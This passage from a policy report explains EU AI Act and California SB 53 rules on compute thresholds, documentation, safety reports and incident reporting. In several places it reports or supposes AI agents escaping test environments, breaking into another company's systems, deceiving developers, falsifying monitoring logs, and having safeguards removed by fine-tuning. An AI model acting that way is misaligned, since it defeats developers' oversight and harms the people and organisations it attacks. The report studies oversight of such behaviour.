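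Developers may leave out compute spent on safety tests and other evaluations, on experiments that only taught their staff something, and on separate models that score the main model's answers during training. They may also leave out compute spent training the "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would include teacher models when counting the cost and compute of the models that learn from them. For example, the developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 had learned from. When a threshold carries legal duties, companies have a reason to move work into whatever the rules exempt. The paper proposes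 seven principles to prevent this without discouraging safety work. The Commission's rules, published later that year, follow some of them.

| What Casper and colleagues propose | What the EU does at the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|
| Count everything the project used, including teacher models and discarded versions | Counts discarded synthetic data, but not teacher models' training or failed experiments |
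| Leave out free, open resources made by others | Leaves out public synthetic data, but counts the training behind any existing weights built into the model |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Leaves out safety tests, but counts safety training that changes the model's parameters |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Allows a 30% margin |
| Require an itemised report that officials can audit | Asks for a total and a description of the method |
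| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Has a threshold for compute only |
| Update thresholds and counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months | Requires updates to the threshold "when necessary" |

Some of these differences matter little. Training a model to refuse criminal requests takes a tiny share of total compute, so counting it should not discourage developers from doing it. The exemption for teacher models matters more, because a company could train a very large teacher for its own use and release only a smaller student that stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could still designate the student, but it would first have to notice it. Even for models above the threshold, omissions would be hard to spot in a notice that gives only a compute total and a method. An itemised report would make them easier to spot.

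The proposal for a separate cost threshold addresses another way around the rules, in which a developer stays under a single limit by shifting between human-written text, which is expensive but takes no compute, and machine-written text, which is cheap but takes a lot. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as which later model's total should include the compute used for basic research that led to a better training method. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had recommended leaving out discarded versions of a model and calculations that the hardware repeats to save memory. Casper and colleagues saw loopholes in this, but the Commission also left out the repeated calculations.

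### Changing another company's model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission generally treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if its changes took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the changes would need to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

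A company over the limit has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were this large and called the rule "primarily forward-looking".

The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. As a result, companies can substantially change the largest models without having to report the changes. Casper and colleagues observe that modest amounts of further work can substantially alter a highly capable model. Removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning would probably take far less than a third of the original compute.

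### Whether compute still picks out the right models

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the view that it is becoming a worse one. Grok 4 took a record amount of compute to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. DeepSeek-V3 gained much of its ability from a teacher model whose training compute the EU would not count. The EU's method counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, because that training changes the model's parameters, but not the compute a model uses after release.

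Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024 would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, far below the threshold.

This could be an argument for lowering the threshold or for raising it, depending on what regulators want to catch. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission does not regard them as a fixed level. By that definition, a new model that only matches the abilities of 2024 no longer qualifies, and the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. But if a model could help someone make a weapon in 2024, a cheaper model with the same ability is just as dangerous today, and more people can afford to build it, which favors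 a lower threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which fits the relative definition better. The figure was still 10^25 in the version of the Act in force from 27 July 2026.

Heim and Koessler's defence of the threshold as a first filter suited the American system, where crossing the threshold led to a set of questions. It suits the EU less well, because a developer above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate its model, reduce the model's risks and secure it against theft, even while arguing for an exemption. Still, the Commission can exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes and designate ones that it misses. This makes an outdated threshold tolerable as long as the Commission has enough staff to decide individual cases, which becomes harder as more models cross the threshold.

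Epoch AI counted 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and that figure is almost certainly too low now. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A complete list would replace outside estimates with an official count.

### Documentation kept for the AI Office

The notice tells the Commission that a large model exists. How the developer made it goes into technical documentation, which *Article 53* requires for every general-purpose model. *Annex XI* to the Act lists the minimum contents:

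- the model's intended tasks, design, number of parameters, licence and release date;
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- where the training data came from, how much there was, and how the developer selected and cleaned it;
- the compute used for training and the time it took;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also document in detail their evaluations, any adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together.

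According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a developer that does not know its model's energy use can work it out from the computing resources. For example, if each of the 10,000 chips in the 30-day run above drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run would have used about 10 gigawatt-hours.

Developers keep this documentation up to date and hand it over only when the AI Office asks. Under the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. It must keep what it receives confidential. This spares developers the routine filings that American trade associations complained about, but the information reaches the government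 only if an official is suspicious, or at least curious, enough to ask for it.

Developers must also prepare a separate set of documents for companies that build products on their models, and supply it without waiting for a request from the authorities. Open-source developers are exempt from preparing either set if they charge nothing for the model and publish its weights and design. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

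### The public summary of training data

Every developer of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers, must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must name the large public datasets they used, describe private ones in general terms, and state whether they trained on their own users' data. For material collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers do not have to list individual works.

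The summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. If the developer then trains the model on additional data that changes the summary, it must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Of these duties, this is the closest to a scheduled report, although a developer that does no more training never has to publish an update.

Outsiders cannot use the summary to check a developer's compute estimate. The form gives only three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that range corresponds to anything from 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. However, developers also list on the form which AI models generated any synthetic data, including models they have not released. This could alert the AI Office when a small model was trained on the output of a powerful one.

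Large developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies published only brief descriptions of their training data, with far less detail than the form requires. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary that developers had published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major developer.

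Many more summaries appeared before the Commission could impose fines. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, the research group of two of the paper's authors, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab's running list of missing summaries, which it calls preliminary, has included models from Google, Amazon, IBM and Anthropic. The published summaries varied in quality, and some left out required information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for related models, which often revealed important differences between the models. Google used single documents for broad families of models, so a copyright holder may be unable to tell which model was trained on which data.

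## The European Union: safety reports and serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk duties beyond technical documentation and training data summaries. They must test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

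Article 55 gives no deadlines in days or months. Those come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to report repeatedly, starting before a model's release and continuing while it is on the market.

### Who signed the Code

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went far beyond what the Act requires. Many signatories are small companies whose models are far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the safety chapter does not affect them. The chapter's chairs wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page,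 that they drafted it assuming only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

A company that refuses to sign still has to comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. By its own terms, the Code is a guide, and signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main practical difference is that a signatory has a fixed number of days to report an incident, whereas Meta must report "without undue delay", a phrase the Act does not define in days. The AI Office may well measure Meta against the Code's deadlines, but Meta could argue that they do not bind it.

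### From the safety framework to the Model Report

The cycle starts with the safety framework, which covers all of a company's models. The company uses it to define levels of risk, state which levels it would accept, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. These forecasts could be among the most useful information the AI Office receives, because they concern models that do not exist yet.

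The Model Report covers the risks and safeguards of one model or several related ones. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March that a training run will cross the threshold, and releases the model in the EU on 1 September. If this is its first such model, the Code sets the following timetable.

| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Gives notice of the training run | The notice |
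| By 29 March | Confirms its safety framework | The unredacted framework, within five business days |
| 1 September | Releases the model | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| By 22 September | Completes the Model Report, if it was late | The full Model Report |
| By 1 March, a year after the notice | Updates the Model Report, unless an exception applies | The updated Model Report |
| By 1 September, a year after release | Reassesses its framework | Any new version of the framework, within five business days |

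In the Model Report, the developer has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. If the developer cannot show that the risks are acceptable, the Code requires it to hold the model back or add safeguards. The developer makes this decision, and no official has to approve it.

Much of the rest is evidence for the decision. The developer must supply:

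- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities;
- a description of its safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
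- its plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ.

The random samples let officials check whether a test measured what the developer thinks it did. A score of 20% on a test of hacking skill might mean that the model lacks the skill or that it kept refusing to try. Officials can tell which by reading the transcripts, and they can ask for more samples.

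In addition to the training notice, the developer must report discoveries that change the risks from AI more generally, such as a cheaper way to train models or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Developers give the AI Office the full report, except for anything national security law requires them to remove. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

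A developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any changes to the wider risks. Even a report that is on time may arrive on the day of release, leaving officials no time to read it before people start using the model. The AI Office learns early that a large model is coming and how the developer plans to assess it, but may not see the test results until the model is out.

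Tying the Model Report to release also delays reporting on internal use. A company might use a model for months to write code or run experiments before releasing it, and no report is due during that time unless the Commission counts such use as placing the model on the market. The eventual report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, so officials would learn of this use afterwards.

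### Events and intervals that require an update

A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better tests that cast doubt on the old ones. An increase in the computing power the model uses to answer questions also counts, which partly makes up for the 10^25 threshold not including it.

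Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update, even when they involve another company's model with similar abilities. If one developer's agent escapes from a test environment, its rivals may have to reconsider whether their own agents could do the same. They can do this only if they hear about the escape, and the Code does not require developers to tell one another.

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update to its safety report, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For other events it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

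Developers must also update the safety reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with wide exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been fully assessed. Leading developers release new models so often that they may rarely have to file these updates.

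The company must also review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or is not being followed. In the review, the company has to record each time it broke its own rules, and why. Regulators would find this record valuable, but the Code requires signatories to send only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for the review.

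### Deadlines for serious incidents

When a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, the time it has to report depends on the harm.

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
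| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply if the company has not confirmed that its model caused the harm but considers it reasonably likely. It may miss them only in exceptional circumstances.

In the initial report, the company gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can analyze the root causes later, but that analysis must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The company must also report any related patterns it has found, such as a series of near misses.

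The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. For example, a company that learns on 1 June that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack must report by 6 June. If it reports on 6 June and resolves the incident on 10 August, updates are due by 4 July and 1 August, and the final report is due by 9 October. The company must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the record, whichever is later.

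The company largely controls when these periods start and end. The first begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it starts later if the company does not look for incidents. To counter this, the Code tells signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to explain to users and business customers how to report problems. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, and the company is the first to judge whether it has done so.

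According to the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts that the principle will necessarily hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the Code offers no safe harbour. A company has to report which of its safeguards failed, and the office that receives the report can fine it for having inadequate safeguards.

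### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*).

Cybersecurity breaches are not on this list, although the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so if thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them, a company could argue that nothing reportable has happened. The Code tells signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which favours reporting, but a company that has not signed could make that argument more strongly. A government would especially want early warning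 of stolen weights, because nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

The word "indirectly" is open to dispute too. If a doctor follows a model's wrong advice and the patient dies, the link is fairly clear. It is less clear when someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, because the company may not be able to tell whether the conversations contributed. "Irreversible" is also hard to apply. An attack that cuts off a city's electricity for six hours is serious, but engineers can restore the supply, so the two-day deadline might not apply unless someone was hurt or equipment was destroyed.

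Companies have 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights, but whether a system has unlawfully discriminated is often a question for a court, which may take years to answer it. Under the Code, companies should report a breach if they suspect that their model caused it, but the Code doesn't specify how sure they must be that a breach occurred.

The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas Article 55 applies to companies that develop the underlying models. A developer may know little about a product that another company has built on its model. The developer then depends on that company or news reports to find out what went wrong.

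### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, demand documents and information, order companies to correct problems, and impose fines. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

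The office started with the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Developers whose models pose systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was very cooperative and that the requests are a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready. The office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of break-ins by their AI agents.

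It has also opened three channels that do not depend on developers: a complaint form for the public, one for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These channels matter because a Model Report is a company's own account. The company chooses most of the tests, runs many of them and interprets the results. In November, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, including their compute use and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

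Verifying developers' reports requires staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained its new powers. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100, with 200 people working on the Act as a whole. They also thought the Commission's pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit people who could otherwise work for an AI company or Britain's AI Security Institute. Thirty-six people could read the reports of 15 developers with some care, but repeating even a small share of the tests would be much harder.

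*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, extended the office's supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. When inspecting these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. The law requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

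### High-risk systems in hiring, medicine and other fields

The Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, which it defines by their use rather than by the compute used to train them. One group includes systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the other is AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it took only a few hours to train on one computer.

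Article 72 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale. The supplier must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, and must include it in the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard form for this plan. The 2026 amendments replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that suppliers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. This should make the work easier for suppliers, but authorities may find it harder to compare plans.

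The supplier reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This is the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives deadlines close to the Code's: ten days for a death, two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 for most other cases. Unlike the Code, it has no five-day category for cybersecurity. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A supplier can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

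The supplier must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the European Commission of the incident immediately. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. A single hospital or employer would rarely see enough cases to notice such a pattern.

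Suppliers often depend on their customers for this information. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, if they identify a serious incident, to immediately inform first the supplier and then the authorities. Suppose an employer discovers that its screening software has been rejecting applicants because of their age. It must tell the software's supplier at once, and the supplier has at most 15 days to report. Under the wording of Article 73, this period may start when the employer becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that waits a week could use up nearly half of the supplier's time.

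Where the report goes depends on who built the system. If a start-up made the screening software using another company's model, the start-up reports to the national authority, and the model's developer might also have to report the same incident to the AI Office under Article 55. If the model's developer made the software itself, the developer reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where the developer or its representative is based.

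Under the AI Act, suppliers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already require them to report deaths and serious injuries. If a scanner missed tumours, its supplier would report this under the medical device rules. If it missed them mainly in patients of one ethnic group, the supplier might also have to report it under the AI Act. The same limit applies to some other systems whose suppliers have equivalent reporting duties elsewhere in EU law.

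### When the high-risk rules start

The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

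The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page. It does not mention Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, which are in the ninth chapter. Even so, Article 73 probably applies to no system until the later dates, because the rules that determine which systems are legally high-risk are postponed. The deployer's duty to inform the supplier is postponed too. On a literal reading, however, suppliers have had to report serious incidents since August 2026. A supplier that learns of a death before the later dates would still be wise to report it.

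Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. A supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can generally keep selling that system without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid changing the design afterward, even though software that nobody updates may be more likely to fail.

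## California: quarterly risk summaries and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, creates four reporting duties: a published safety framework, a transparency report with each new model, quarterly risk summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The quarterly summaries are meant to cover a company's internal use of a model while it is happening, whereas the EU's Model Report describes that use only after the model's release.

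### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. The law does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU generally counts.

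A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

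California does not require developers to report that a training run has crossed the threshold, whereas the EU requires notice within two weeks. If a company does not disclose a large model, Cal OES may not know that the company has to file reports.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

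- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. The definition is far narrower than the EU's definition of a serious incident. A hiring model that discriminates against thousands of applicants would not pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

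### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but it is then legally required to follow what it has written. This gives the company a reason to promise less or to write vaguely.

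The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the public may learn of the change only after the company has acted on it. For example, a developer that loosened a safeguard on 1 June and released a model on 10 June could publish the change and its reasons as late as 1 July.

The transparency report is due by the time the company makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. The law does not require test transcripts or a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable,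 both of which are part of the EU's Model Report.

Many developers already publish a "system card" describing a new model's abilities and safety tests, and the law accepts one as a transparency report if it contains the required information. For example, OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February with a model for writing software. OpenAI said it was treating the model as having "High" capability in biology, with the corresponding safeguards, and that the model did not reach "High" in AI self-improvement. These ratings come from OpenAI's own framework, so a reader needs the framework as well as the card to understand them.

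Companies may remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what they need to protect, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break these rules.

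### Summaries of the risks of internal use

A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it only uses internally or shares with an outside firm mainly for testing, because the law counts neither as deployment. Until the model is released, the summaries to Cal OES are the only scheduled reports in which the state might learn about it.

The default interval is three months, but a company can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule. A company could argue that reporting once a year is reasonable, though annual summaries would be much less useful as a warning.

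Companies must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 does not specify what an assessment should contain or how long the summary should be. The contents depend partly on the company's own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks. A developer that has promised detailed assessments will have much more to summarise than one that has promised little, which can send a page or two.

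### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm.

| What happens | Harm required before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm from that event, which on the natural reading means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
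| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially greater catastrophic risk |

Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the same theft within five days. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition of an incident, which includes a theft of weights that damages property, but that definition does not determine what developers must report to the state.

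Deception is the only category that can give an early warning. To qualify, the model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, so tricking a customer or another company is not enough. The behaviour must also occur outside a test "designed to elicit" it. Hiding its actions during a test of its programming skills might count, since that test was not designed to elicit deception. The developer must then decide whether the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to judge, and a developer can easily avoid deciding.

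The requirement of actual harm was added late in the bill's passage. A California Assembly committee analysis says the changes included narrowing some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". The same round of changes limited the framework duty to large developers and gave developers with revenue under $500 million a simpler transparency report. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version with a $100 million revenue threshold that would also have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. The final law does not require that disclosure.

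### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the developer learns on 3 March that a model has been falsifying monitoring logs during ordinary work, and the behaviour meets the conditions above, the report is due by 18 March. The report only has to include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Amending the report if the developer learns more is optional, whereas the EU Code requires both updates and a final report.

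If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency rather than Cal OES, the office that collects AI incident reports, so Cal OES may learn of the most urgent incidents later. If someone has died but nobody else is at risk, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply and the developer has 15 days to report, compared with ten under the EU Code.

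Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The California Department of Technology directs anyone filing an incident report or internal-use summary to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

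From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed and omits companies' names. If the law covers only a handful of companies and few incidents qualify, Cal OES may be able to reveal little without making a company identifiable. The annual report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether those summaries are any good.

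### Changing the definitions and accepting federal reports

The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It collected public comments through an online form until June 2026. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, whether a company can know in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that the company is covered. Its recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

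This review could correct an outdated compute threshold, but it does not cover the definitions that caused trouble in the law's first year, those of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident."

Cal OES can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules, if its reporting requirements are at least as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, even if they never require it to send California a report. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rules also violates California law. The substitution covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still produce the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

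### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a banned misleading statement, and failing to follow its own framework. A developer that missed four quarterly summaries might owe up to $4 million. For a company just above the group's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's ceiling.

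Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and employees are likely to be the only people who know when a company has hidden something. The law therefore bans retaliation against certain employees who report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

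These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

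### The first year

The first prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity but, according to the Midas Project, did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

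OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model. Fortune described the clarification as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods.

The dispute shows a weakness in asking companies to write the rules they must follow. OpenAI broke no promise if its reading is right, but if the clarification materially changed the framework, it would have had to publish a new version with a justification. The law's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own text could still be in breach. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but could not sue over it.

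In 2026, companies disclosed dozens of incidents in which they had lost control of AI agents. State officials said the best known, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported. A company and the state may therefore disagree about whether a report was due, with no public filing to settle the matter.

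Little public evidence shows what Cal OES has received or how many people read it. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not specify how many staff it should have or what they should know. It has recruited at least one specialist from Oxford, Michael Chen, a researcher who worked on the Carnegie report described below.

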